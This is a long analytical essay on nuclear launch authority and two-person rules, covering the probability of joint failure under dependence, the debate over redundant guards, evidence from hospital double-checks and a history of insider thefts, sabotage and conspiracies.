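American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse plainly illegal ones. The law of war applies to nuclear weapons, so an order to destroy a city for no military purpose would be illegal. In November 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led US Strategic Command, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the military would not follow an unlawful nuclear order. When senators asked what would happen if the president insisted, Kehler said he didn't know.

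The duty to refuse unlawful orders is most useful near the top, where a senior commander may be on the line with the president and can ask what the strike is for. It is much less useful in a launch center, where the crew has no time to investigate and usually can't tell what its missiles are aimed at or why the president chose to attack. Military law also presumes that an order is lawful unless it is obviously criminal. Lawyers review war plans in advance, which may make crews even more likely to assume that an order is legal.

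Even a general with access to the president can judge an order only by the facts available. A strike that would be a crime in peacetime might be lawful self-defense if an enemy were about to launch its own missiles. The legality of the order can therefore depend on the same intelligence that persuaded the president to give it.

### The case for speed

Defenders of sole authority argue that a nuclear attack may leave no time to find a second official, or that the enemy may already have killed that official. A missile fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take less than half as long. After officers had detected and assessed the launch, the president might have only a few minutes before the attack destroyed American missiles in their silos.

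This is a strong argument about retaliation, but it does little to justify letting one person start a nuclear war, because there is usually time for a second opinion when no missiles are on the way. Even for retaliation, the argument is weaker than it looks, since submarines at sea would survive and could respond hours or days later. It matters most to people who think the country must be able to fire its silo-based missiles before they are hit.

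Some defenders of sole authority also want the president to be able to use nuclear weapons first, and quickly. The United States has long told its allies that it might use them in response to an overwhelming conventional attack, and an enemy may take this less seriously if several politicians have to agree. A president might also want to strike first after learning that an enemy was preparing to launch. People who would keep sole authority over first use and people who would end it disagree mainly about how much these possibilities matter.

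### Proposals for a second consent

In a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University made the best-known proposal for requiring consent beyond the president's. Before a nuclear first strike, the defense secretary would have to certify that the order was valid, and the attorney general that it was legal. The president could still respond at once to an attack. Because both officials belong to the executive branch, the plan raises fewer constitutional objections than giving Congress a veto.

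In February 2021 Representative Jimmy Panetta and other House Democrats asked President Biden to consider sharing the authority to launch nuclear weapons. One option in their letter would require the vice president and the speaker of the House to agree to a launch. They pointed out that the president can't remove either official.

Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey's Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act would go further, barring a president from launching a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized such a strike. They introduced the first version in 2016 and have reintroduced it repeatedly, most recently in 2025. No earlier version passed either chamber. The 2025 bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

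| Who must agree to first use | Can the president dismiss them? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Defense secretary and attorney general | Yes | The president chose them and could replace them |
| Vice president and speaker of the House | No | The speaker may be hard to reach and has no military role |
| Congress | No | Slow, and a debate would reveal the plan |

The lower two rows do better on Madison's test, because an attorney general whom the president can fire has little will of his own. The proposal by Betts and Waxman would still be a considerable improvement on the present system, because firing an official takes a little time and alerts other people that something is wrong. An official with a legal duty to certify an order would also be in a much stronger position than Schlesinger, who had to invent his role. The most serious legal objection to the congressional bill is that Congress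 can't dictate which weapons the president, as commander in chief, uses once a war has begun. Supporters reply that starting a nuclear war is the kind of decision the Constitution reserves for Congress.

### A valid order from a manipulated president

Most discussion of sole authority is about a president who is drunk, unstable or reckless. A sober president who has been deceived or persuaded may be harder to stop, because nothing about his behavior would alarm the people around him. According to his biographers, Montesinos boasted that Fujimori was completely malleable and did nothing without his knowledge. Montesinos may have exaggerated, but an adviser who controls what a leader hears can influence how the leader's powers are used without holding the office.

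Suppose someone uses false evidence to convince an American president that an enemy will attack within hours, and the president orders a strike. The officers who check the codes find them correct because the order did come from the president. A lawyer who accepts the evidence may conclude that the strike is lawful self-defense. The launch crews carry out the order, and the manipulator has not had to contact any of them.

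Larger or more strictly screened crews do not protect against a valid order. They may even make the president a more attractive target, since an outsider could win over one person instead of several officers in different launch centers. If a second official had the power to refuse, the outsider would also have to persuade that official, who would be a real obstacle only if able to check the evidence without relying on the people who had briefed the president.

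## How much protection a second person adds

In any two-person arrangement, such as one that gives a second official a say over a nuclear order, the second person helps only by refusing when the first goes along. Simple probability shows how much protection this adds.

### The pair formula

Suppose that a harmful act needs the consent of two people, and that a person "fails" by going along with it. Each fails with probability p. The act then goes ahead with probability

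P(both fail) = p × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

If the two fail independently, the first person's failure doesn't change the chance that the second fails, so the last term is also p and the pair fails with probability p². Two people who each fail 1 time in 100 would both fail 1 time in 10,000. If the second person always copies the first, the last term is 1, and the pair fails as often as one person alone.

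In the earlier example, which used invented figures, the two missile officers failed independently, so adding the second made a wrongful launch a thousand times less likely. If the second officer instead went along in half the cases where the first had failed, the pair would launch wrongly about 1 time in 2,000, and adding the second officer would only halve the risk.

### Five levels of dependence

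Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have long needed numbers between these extremes. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out a method for estimating how often plant staff will misread a gauge or leave a valve in the wrong position. They considered it "most unusual" for a worker and the colleague who checks the work to fail independently. Complete dependence between two people is also unusual, though less so. They divided the range into five levels:

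| Dependence | Chance that the second fails, given that the first has | That chance when p = 0.01 | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.01 | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 (about 1 in 1,700) |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 (about 1 in 660) |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 (about 1 in 200) |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 (1 in 100) |

The three middle formulas raise p toward 1 by a twentieth of the remaining distance for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and half for high. The second person's chance of failing is therefore at least 1/20, 1/7 or 1/2, however small p is. Under high dependence, a second person can at most halve the failure rate, even if both people are very good at their jobs.

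Swain and Guttmann chose the fractions by judgment. They first tried a quarter, a half and three quarters, but dropped that scheme because even "low" dependence gave results far from independence. They chose the present values because these gave believable answers for ordinary plant work, and they urged analysts to use real data when available.

The formulas were also designed for errors, so applying them to compromised insiders is only an analogy. Nobody is trying to make an operator misread a gauge, but a recruiter can choose which two people to approach and when. On the other hand, a person who refuses a bribe may report it, which has no equivalent in gauge reading. The table is best used as a scale for thinking about pairs, and its last column is not an estimate of the risk of a real conspiracy.

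Dependence makes two officers behave more like a single person, which weakens the protection but also makes them less likely to obstruct a valid order. If each officer has a chance p of failing to act, the chance that at least one fails is 2p minus the chance that both do. When p is 1 percent, that chance is 1.99 percent for independent officers and about 1.5 percent for highly dependent ones.

### Where dependence comes from

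According to Swain and Guttmann, dependence grows as two tasks come closer together in space, time or function. Dependence between people grows with their similarity in status, training, responsibility and other social and psychological factors. Two missile officers on the same shift are close in nearly all these ways. In their handbook, Swain and Guttmann advise analysts who are unsure between two levels of dependence to assume the higher one.

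Dependence also varies with the kind of failure. Swain and Guttmann use the example of someone preparing a tax return. If he repeats the arithmetic a day later, he will probably catch a slip, because he has forgotten the first calculation. If he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, he will probably misunderstand it again. If he gives a tax firm a false but believable record of his expenses, the firm can't catch the error, however good its accountants are, because it works only from what he supplied.

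Approvers who rely on the same false briefing are in the same position as that firm. The same two officers could be nearly independent for careless slips, moderately dependent for bribery (both may be badly paid) and almost completely dependent for a forged report that reaches them both. A designer therefore needs a separate estimate for each route to compromise, because a pair that performs well in maintenance may offer no protection against deception.

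Even a fairly rare shared cause can account for most joint failures. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician calibrating three instruments. If he got each one wrong independently 1 time in 100, he would get all three wrong 1 time in a million. But he might also set up his test equipment wrongly 1 time in 100, which would make all three instruments seem to need the same adjustment. They judged that the second odd reading would make him suspicious nine times out of ten. That leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that he miscalibrates all three, a thousand times the figure for independent errors.

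Shared causes of failure also limit how much protection additional people add. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* points out that no number of backups can bring the failure rate below the rate of the common cause. Suppose that each person fails 1 time in 100, and that a tenth of those failures come from an argument or forgery that would fool everyone. Two people then fail together about 1 time in 925. A third person lowers the rate only to about 1 in 1,000, and adding more people cannot lower it below that.

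In principle, dependence can also be negative, so that one person's failure makes the other more careful. Swain and Guttmann mention rivalry between workers as a cause, but leave negative dependence out of their formulas because people in power plants usually cooperate. Madison hoped for something similar between branches of government. If a senator examines a proposal more closely because the president wants it, the chance that both fail can be lower than p².

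### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could produce less security. He described three ways this might happen: common-mode failure, social shirking and overcompensation.

Sagan illustrates common-mode failure with an airliner, in an example reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A second engine can keep the plane flying if the first one stops, but it can also explode and destroy the first. Sagan assumed that 40 percent of engine failures would disable all the other engines too. If each engine failed on 1 flight in 100, a figure chosen here for easy arithmetic, a one-engine plane would crash on 100 flights in 10,000,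 a two-engine plane on about 80 and a three-engine plane on about 120. The second engine makes the plane safer, but adding a third makes it more dangerous than it was with one. Boeing made a similar calculation when it gave the 777 two engines.

An extra armed guard, like an extra engine, can add risk, because one traitor can shoot the others or open the gate. This is less true of a two-person rule, because the second person can't perform an act alone if it needs both people's consent. The danger returns if the second person gets keys, codes or knowledge that they could use without the first.

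To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a single guard is 75 percent effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards would then each be 60 percent effective, three would each be 45 percent effective, and six would provide no protection.

Overcompensation happens when people take greater risks because they have a backup. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster joint. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, worried that the first seal might close too slowly. Four senior managers who had supported a delay changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal. The cold had the same effect on both seals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributes the decision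 to rules and an engineering culture that had come to accept such risks. But Sagan's account fits what the managers later said about relying on the second seal.

In a two-person rule, the equivalent would be a commander who certifies an officer despite doubts because a partner will always be there. The partner's commander may reason the same way. Neither officer is then checked properly, and each is less reliable than one certified to work alone would be.

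Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, adds that dedicated workers defeat safeguards that keep them from getting the job done, for instance by propping open locked doors with wastebaskets. He also suspects shirking among the more than 100 people who took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose capsule crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. The reviewers may have relied on one another, as Norman thinks, or they may have shared a mistaken assumption about the design, and the crash alone isn't enough to determine which.

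### Bunn's reply

Bunn replied in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* that Sagan's alarming result came from subtracting a fixed amount from every guard's effectiveness each time a guard is added. If each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by a fixed proportion, that effectiveness never reaches zero. The table compares Sagan's assumption with two of Bunn's, for guards who act independently in a force that succeeds if at least one of them does.

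| Guards | Each new guard costs the others 15 points | Each new guard costs the others 15 percent | Each new guard costs the others 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The models give sharply different results for a sixth guard, but in all of them adding a second guard improves protection. Shirking would have to be much stronger to cancel that benefit. For two independent guards to be no better than one who is 75 percent effective, each would have to drop to 50 percent. More generally, two independent guards do at least as well as one with failure probability p as long as each one's failure probability is no higher than the square root of p. If one person fails 1 time in 100, two independent people could each become ten times as likely to fail before the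 pair did worse.

That margin disappears if the two people's failures are dependent. Under high dependence, the pair fails a little more than half as often as either member, so it does worse than one careful person once each member becomes about twice as careless. Shirking and dependence together are therefore far more dangerous than either alone.

Bunn thought that more guards might make each one more effective, besides providing enough people for a two-person rule. Guards at some American plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. But Bunn gave further reasons for caution about rapid expansion, including longer hours, hasty background checks and lower pay, and he cited some evidence that all three were occurring at American plants. He concluded that nobody knew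 the shape of the curve, and that it might differ between sites and cultures. He suggested gathering data from the mock attacks that plants already use to test their guards, though he expected people to shirk less when they knew they were being tested.

Other specialists questioned whether Sagan had chosen the right comparison. George Apostolakis doubted that an additional guard counts as a backup, because one guard may be unable to do the whole job. This objection applies less to a two-person rule, because either member should be able to stop a harmful act alone.

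### A simulation of the three mechanisms

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation, and the results supported two of them. In a conference version of the model, a country starts with eight guards but needs ten. Managers notice the shortfall after a delay and hire more.

Common-mode failure was the only mechanism that was enough on its own to make security decline after an initial rise. The managers in the model could properly supervise only ten guards. As the force grew beyond that, terrorists found it easier to place people in it. These infiltrators made the terrorists stronger, and the managers responded to the new shortfall by hiring still more guards.

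Shirking alone didn't cause such a decline, but it wasted effort and made infiltration worse. In Ghaffarzadegan's equations, 12 guards did the work of about eight, and about 17 did the work of ten. Overcompensation alone didn't cause a decline either, but it led managers to open more risky facilities, which left the country with less margin when infiltration became a problem. When supervision expanded along with the guard force, security reached the desired level despite all three mechanisms.

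The simulation shows how the mechanisms interact, but it provides no evidence of how strong they are. Ghaffarzadegan chose the numbers, and the decline in security follows largely from the assumption that supervision stays fixed while the force grows. It is still reasonable to conclude that an organization that adds people to a sensitive task should add the means to vet and supervise them at the same time.

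### Do second checkers check less carefully?

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it, so hospitals have tested a two-person rule far more often than armed forces have. Drug errors are frequent enough to count, and most are honest mistakes.

*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study that compared wards' error rates with one checker and with two. Errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medications with a second checker, a reduction of 29 percent. The researchers doubted that so small an effect mattered clinically.

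By the pair formula, two checkers who failed independently at the single-checker rate of 2.98 errors per 1,000 would together let through only about nine errors per million. The actual figure was 2,120 per million. If the first nurse was as careful as a nurse working alone, the second missed about 71 percent of what the first had missed, which would put their dependence between "high" and "complete". The comparison can't distinguish this from shirking, in which the first nurse relaxes because a second check is coming. Some errors may also have occurred after the check, when neither nurse could have caught them.

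Later research looked at how nurses carry out the check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of studies, describes observations by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses performed more than 90 percent of the required double-checks, but only about 1 percent of checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's words or actions had already suggested the answer to the second. These "primed" checks did not significantly reduce errors. Inspecting the form for two signatures would not have revealed this lack of independence.

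In a simulated drug-safety exercise described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants found or avoided a median of six of eight planted errors and hazards, but performed a median of only one of the seven steps in the double-check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30 percent completed any other step. This shows that people who are fairly good at spotting hazards can still skip most of a formal check. It doesn't prove that the participants were relying on a colleague, because they may have been unfamiliar with the procedure or found it artificial.

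The evidence is too weak to settle how much double-checking helps. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies it covered hadn't defined independent checking or measured whether staff did it, so they may have tested a rule that staff mostly didn't follow. Surveys can't settle the question either. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Those that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as those that double-checked every drug, yet units with no second check weren't clearly worse than units that checked everything. Units with many errors may have introduced checks in response, or may have reported their errors more honestly.

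Research on bystanders suggests another reason two people can miss what one would notice. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. When students were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke within six minutes. When they were in groups of three strangers, someone reported it in only 38 percent of the groups. If the three had acted independently, at least one would have reported it in about 98 percent of groups. Many seem to have taken the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Officers with a duty to speak up should do better than these students, but a partner's silence could reassure them in the same way.

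### What to estimate first

When an organization relies on a pair, the dependence between the two people usually matters more than each person's reliability. Most organizations put their effort into judging individual reliability, because that is what certification is for. Suppose a designer believes that two officers each fail 1 time in 100, independently, and so expects the pair to fail once in 10,000 cases. If each officer is twice as likely to fail as the designer believes, the pair will fail four times in 10,000. If the designer is right about each officer but their dependence is high, the pair will fail about 50 times in 10,000.

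Individual reliability still matters. Halving each officer's failure rate roughly halves the pair's rate if their failures are highly dependent, and quarters it if they are independent. Individual reliability matters more when each officer is quite likely to fail, because the pair's failure rate under independence, p², is then closer to the single officer's rate, p. But a designer who doesn't know how dependent the failures are can't tell whether the second person divides the risk by a hundred or by two.

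Dependence is also easier to measure than an individual's failure rate, at least for errors. A trainer can ask the first member of a team to make a deliberate mistake and see whether the second catches it. In 20 drills, the second person should miss about one mistake if dependence is low and about ten if it is high. Observing even a few failures by someone who fails 1 time in 100 would take hundreds of trials.

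Such drills will probably make a pair look more independent than it is. People are more alert when they expect a test, and a trainer's invented mistake may be easier to spot than one that fooled a competent colleague. A better drill would reuse mistakes and false orders that have already deceived someone in the same job, and have the first officer argue for the wrong course with the conviction of someone who believed in it.

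## How the safeguards held in past insider cases

People in a drill know that nothing terrible will happen, so real cases are a better guide to how safeguards fail. But the recorded cases are a biased sample, because investigators mostly write about insiders who got caught or did visible damage. Many of those insiders never had to defeat a two-person rule or a reliability program, because there wasn't one or the people responsible for it had stopped applying it. Cases in which several insiders overcame a safeguard together are rarer, though more common than most nuclear security experts seem to assume.

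### Insiders who met no real obstacle

Leonid Smirnov was a trusted, longtime employee of the Luch nuclear plant in Podolsk, near Moscow. In 1992 he stole 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which is suitable for a weapon. Bunn and Sagan call this one of the first well-documented thefts of such material. He acted on his own initiative, taking small amounts over several months in the hope of finding a buyer. The police found the uranium by luck when they arrested acquaintances of his for an unrelated theft.

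The plant relied largely on its uranium accounts, which are a weak defense where workers handle uranium as a powder or liquid, because some of it always goes missing in processing. Nearly all the stolen weapons-usable material that authorities have seized seems to have come from plants of this type, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*. A background check would only have confirmed what Smirnov's managers already believed about him. Requiring a competent colleague to be present whenever he handled uranium would have been a serious obstacle, since he would have had to recruit the colleague or give up.

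Rodney Wilkinson bombed the Koeberg nuclear power plant in South Africa out of conviction in 1982. Wilkinson, a white man who worked at the site, took plans of the plant to the African National Congress, the banned movement fighting apartheid, which then asked him to carry out the attack himself. He put explosives on the steel head of a reactor's pressure vessel. The plant had not yet begun operating, and nobody died. Whatever rules covered that part of the site did not prevent one man from bringing explosives to the most sensitive part of a reactor.

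Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI faced only weak safeguards. Ames sold secrets to Moscow for money and bought a house for $540,000 in cash. A colleague reported his sudden wealth in 1989, but the CIA's inquiry into his finances dragged on for years, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

Hanssen spied for Moscow, with breaks, for 22 years before his arrest in 2001. As a counterintelligence specialist, he knew which transfers within the FBI would require a polygraph test, and he avoided them. He also changed how he contacted the Russians whenever he thought investigators were close. The FBI searched for a spy for years, but its investigators believed he was at the CIA and pursued an innocent officer there. A 2003 Justice Department review listed several motives for Hanssen's spying, including low self-esteem, money and a belief that he could get away with it.

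Neither man needed anyone's consent to take documents, so nothing like a two-person rule applied. That left personnel screening, run by agencies that regarded their own people as an elite. Bunn and Sagan argue that such organizations tend to expect traitors everywhere except among their own staff.

### The doubtful case against Bruce Ivins

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people and infected at least 17 others in 2001. If so, he was an insider who acted alone, perhaps to revive interest in anthrax research and in a vaccine he had helped develop. Schouten notes that nobody has determined his motives.

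*Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes many warnings about Ivins. He told colleagues he was worried about his own mental health. Colleagues liked him and excused his behavior as "Bruce being Bruce". A junior therapist asked her superior whether she should warn people Ivins might harm. The superior requested a full report, then decided it was too long to read. A woman at the laboratory told her boss she was afraid of Ivins, and the boss suggested she work in another part of the building for a while, since Ivins would soon retire.

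He could also work alone at night in a laboratory built for dangerous germs, and investigators treated his unusual hours there before the mailings as evidence against him. Under a two-person rule, anyone secretly preparing anthrax there would have needed a second person to keep quiet about it.

No court tested the evidence, because Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him. The FBI had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. Investigators used genetic tests to trace the anthrax to a flask in Ivins's care, but many other people had access to the flask or to samples from it. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. GAO later criticized how the FBI had validated its genetic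 tests. Bunn and Sagan still think the best available evidence points to Ivins.

The laboratory failed whether or not Ivins was guilty, because its managers let him keep working with anthrax even though a colleague feared him. If he was innocent, the culprit was probably someone else with access to such a laboratory, and that person has escaped detection for 25 years.

### Rules that people stopped following

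A bank in Nevada had a sound two-person rule for opening its vault but did not enforce it, so the manager in charge of the vault could open it alone. One night she pretended to lock the bank's doors, came back later with two accomplices and took $2.7 million. The case is one of 62 crimes in the RAND database that Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues compiled for the Energy Department in *Insider Crime* (1990).

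In the RAND cases, companies often failed to follow their own procedures. These failures contributed to a third of the crimes that insiders committed with outsiders. Where insiders conspired only with one another, 78 percent of the organizations had failed to practice the security measures they advocated. Hoffman and colleagues found this unsurprising, because the conspirators were often the people whose job was to enforce those measures. In one case, a newly promoted guard captain at an armored-car company hid his son's criminal record by processing the son's job application under a false name. The two then robbed one of the company's vehicles.

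One of the most serious known lapses with nuclear weapons involved no compromised insider. On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for a base in Louisiana. All were supposed to carry dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The bomber stood on the airfield overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require. It flew to Louisiana the next day and stood there for several more hours before anyone noticed the nuclear warheads.

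The crew that took the missiles out of storage, the crew that moved them and the bomber's own crew each had checks to perform that could have revealed the mistake. The storage crew skipped its inspection, and later crews seem to have assumed that earlier ones had done theirs. One of the bomber's officers made a spot check, but only of the missiles under the wing that carried dummy warheads. Afterwards the Air Force relieved several commanders and withdrew nuclear certification from about 65 people.

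The two-person rule did not protect those six warheads, because it covers nuclear weapons and nobody realized that these were nuclear. Everyone who handled the missiles after the storage crew shared its mistaken belief. They had all passed the reliability program, which is poorly suited to detecting carelessness across a whole unit. If one member of the storage crew had deliberately substituted the live missiles, the others would have carried them to the aircraft just the same.

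At the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, which stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of weapons, guards and their managers cheated on the mock attacks meant to test the guards. In January 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that the guard contractor, Wackenhut, had been cheating for years. Up to three weeks before a test, managers told the plant's security officers which buildings the attackers would target and how many attackers there would be. They also replaced less prepared guards with better ones and kept extra guards on standby. Wackenhut received "outstanding" ratings and $2.2 million in bonuses. Several participants also said that guards had disabled the sensors that recorded simulated hits, though according to CISAC nobody has fully confirmed this.

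These guards all had the same reason to cheat, which came from their employer's contract and not from an outsider's bribe, and each could tell himself that it was only a game. But the Energy Department used the results to judge whether a real attack would fail. Eight years after the inspector general's report, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences at Y-12 and reached the building that held the uranium. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking them had been broken for months, and the guards had grown tired of going to look.

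### Conspirators and coerced pairs

Indira Gandhi's security officials foresaw some danger from her Sikh bodyguards. In June 1984 the Indian army had attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, and she and her family had received death threats. Some officials suggested posting Sikh guards only on the outer perimeter of her residence. Gandhi refused, because she could hardly claim to lead a secular country while removing Sikh guards from her own house. She was also fond of Beant Singh, a Sikh who had guarded her for years.

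Officials brought in more guards to protect Gandhi against an attack from outside. One of them, Satwant Singh, was a Sikh like Beant Singh, and became the ally Beant Singh needed. The two arranged to be on duty together and shot her on October 31. Gandhi was right that excluding every Sikh would have punished loyal men for other people's politics. Her staff could have kept the Sikh guards close to her but never left her alone with two people who had a strong reason to share the same grievance.

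Beant Singh seems to have been loyal until a few weeks before the killing. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) gives other examples of how quickly people can change. Ilyass Boughalab passed a security review in 2009 and had access to a vital area of the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium, but in late 2012 he left to fight for terrorists in Syria. A German study of foreign fighters found that many had become radical in less than a year, and that 13 percent had shown no sign of it until they turned up in Syria. An investigation repeated every five years can easily miss such rapid changes, so colleagues and supervisors are the main hope of noticing them.

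Two employees of an American nuclear power plant vandalized nuclear fuel to draw attention to what they said were unsafe storage practices. Both had served in the nuclear navy, passed the industry's recommended screening and taken a standard psychological test, but the screening did not identify either as a risk. Hoffman and colleagues had to add "altruism and idealism" to their list of motives to account for them. Of the cases in the RAND database, this is the closest to one in which an argument persuaded insiders to act, although nobody is known to have persuaded these two, and they may have been friends beforehand. Each agreed to damage the plant because he believed it was right, and having a second person present did not prevent it because that person shared the belief.

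The evidence for a Russian conspiracy in 1998 is much thinner. Insiders at one of the country's largest nuclear weapons facilities reportedly tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. The Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic intelligence agency, revealed the plot and took credit for stopping it, which it had an obvious interest in doing. An official responsible for accounting for nuclear material later described the attempt in a little more detail. Neither account identified the material, which Bunn learned from another official in a 2000 interview. If the story is accurate, something stopped the theft, but the public accounts don't show whether it was a two-person rule, a suspicious colleague or an informer, so designers of safeguards can't learn much from the case.

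In the Northern Bank robbery of 2004, a gang held two managers' families hostage and took about £26 million from a vault that took two managers to open. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers, Chris Ward, with taking part willingly and claimed that the kidnapping of his family was a sham. Ward denied this, and a judge acquitted him in 2008, so he should be counted as a victim of coercion, like his colleague.

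Coerced and willing insiders are hard to tell apart because they do much the same things at work, as the prosecutors' suspicion of him suggests. The bank's rule forced the robbers to control two people instead of one, but it gave neither manager a safe way to show that he was acting under threat. An alarm that either could have triggered unnoticed might have helped, although a man whose family is at gunpoint may not dare to use it.

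Of these four groups, only the bank managers are known to have acted under an outsider's control. The bodyguards and the vandals each acted on a conviction shared within their own group, and the Russian group's motives are unclear.

### How common conspiracies are

Insider conspiracies make up a larger share of the RAND database than the one in ten that Bunn and Sagan report. Insiders conspired only with one another in 12 of its 62 crimes, and several insiders worked with outsiders in another eight.

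| Who took part | Crimes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One insider alone | 18 | 29% |
| One insider with outsiders | 24 | 39% |
| Several insiders with outsiders | 8 | 13% |
| Several insiders, no outside partners | 12 | 19% |

Nearly a third of the crimes therefore involved more than one insider. The CISAC panel discussed a Sandia National Laboratories study of major thefts from heavily guarded non-nuclear sites. The study found more cases with several insiders than with one.

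Neither collection is a random sample. The RAND researchers began with 97 incidents, then dropped 22, mostly because too little was known about them, and another 13 because the organizations involved wouldn't cooperate. They picked crimes that resembled a possible attack on a nuclear facility in at least one respect, and none of the victims had security like that of a nuclear site. The figures show that conspiracies happen often enough to plan for, but we can't use them to estimate the chance of one in a missile squadron.

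In most of the 12 conspiracies made up only of insiders, each person already had access to whatever the group stole or damaged, and only two of the crimes needed a particular individual. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the conspiracy mainly gave people psychological support, as when children dare each other. A companion made these crimes easier, which is a problem for a two-person rule because the rule assumes the opposite. The conspirators also tended to steal small amounts over a long period. This was the pattern in 83 percent of their crimes, compared with 31 percent of those that insiders committed with outsiders.

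In 19 of the 32 crimes that involved both insiders and outsiders, the participants knew each other before anyone planned the crime. In ten they met for the purpose, and in three the connection is unclear. The idea came from the insider in 12 cases and from the outsider in nine. Four of those nine outsiders belonged to extremist groups, and each group already had a member with influence over the insider. Hoffman and colleagues thought that an outsider could also befriend an insider to recruit them later, but this takes time, which probably explains why so many relied on friends, relatives and lovers.

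Guards were responsible for 41 percent of the database's crimes against guarded targets. They have access to the valuables, often control the alarms and may be alone at night, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean they are less honest than other employees. It also excludes unguarded sites, where no guard could have committed the crime. Still, it is a reason to have safeguards against the guards themselves. Bodyguards can also be a danger to the people they protect. Ahmed Wali Karzai, the Afghan president's brother and a powerful official, was killed in 2011 by his principal guard, who had worked with the family for seven years.

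The largest recent set of figures on collusion comes from fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collected 2,402 cases that its members had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. According to ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the number of people involved made a large difference to the cost:

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
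| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Almost half of these frauds had more than one perpetrator, and those with three or more cost nearly six times as much as those with one. ACFE suggests that people who work together can get around controls more easily. Large frauds may also need more people, in which case the size of the opportunity would explain both the number of perpetrators and the loss. Other employees made up 48 percent of the accomplices, and outsiders included vendors (29 percent) and customers (11 percent).

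Certification would have had difficulty screening out many of the people in the survey. Eighty-eight percent had no known history of fraud charges or convictions. Thirty-nine percent lived beyond their means, as Ames did, which was the most common warning sign. Sixteen percent showed none of the warning signs the survey asked about. Most of these people were stealing money for themselves, so the survey provides little evidence about someone who has come to believe that a harmful act is right. It does undermine the idea that collusion between two or three employees is so difficult that a designer can ignore it.

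### The missing nuclear disaster

Despite these failures, nobody is known to have launched or detonated a nuclear weapon without authorization. Tens of thousands of people have had access to such weapons for decades, and some of them were drunk, angry or mentally ill. Simple arithmetic shows which claims this record can support, and how strongly.

If the American military's reliability program covered an average of 100,000 people over the 16 years from 1975 to 1990, they served about 1.6 million person-years in nuclear duty without an unauthorized launch or detonation. If the true rate had been one such event per 500,000 person-years, the chance of having none in that period would have been about 4 percent. The record is therefore good evidence that people in these jobs very rarely cause a disaster on their own initiative when locks, partners and guards are in place.

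The same calculation doesn't work for persuasion, because no one tried to persuade most of those people. A calculation for persuasion should count only serious attempts to win over the people who could misuse a weapon. The next table shows how high a persuader's success rate could have been while still leaving a 5 percent chance that every attempt would fail.

| Serious attempts, all of which failed | Success rate the record can't rule out |
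|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |

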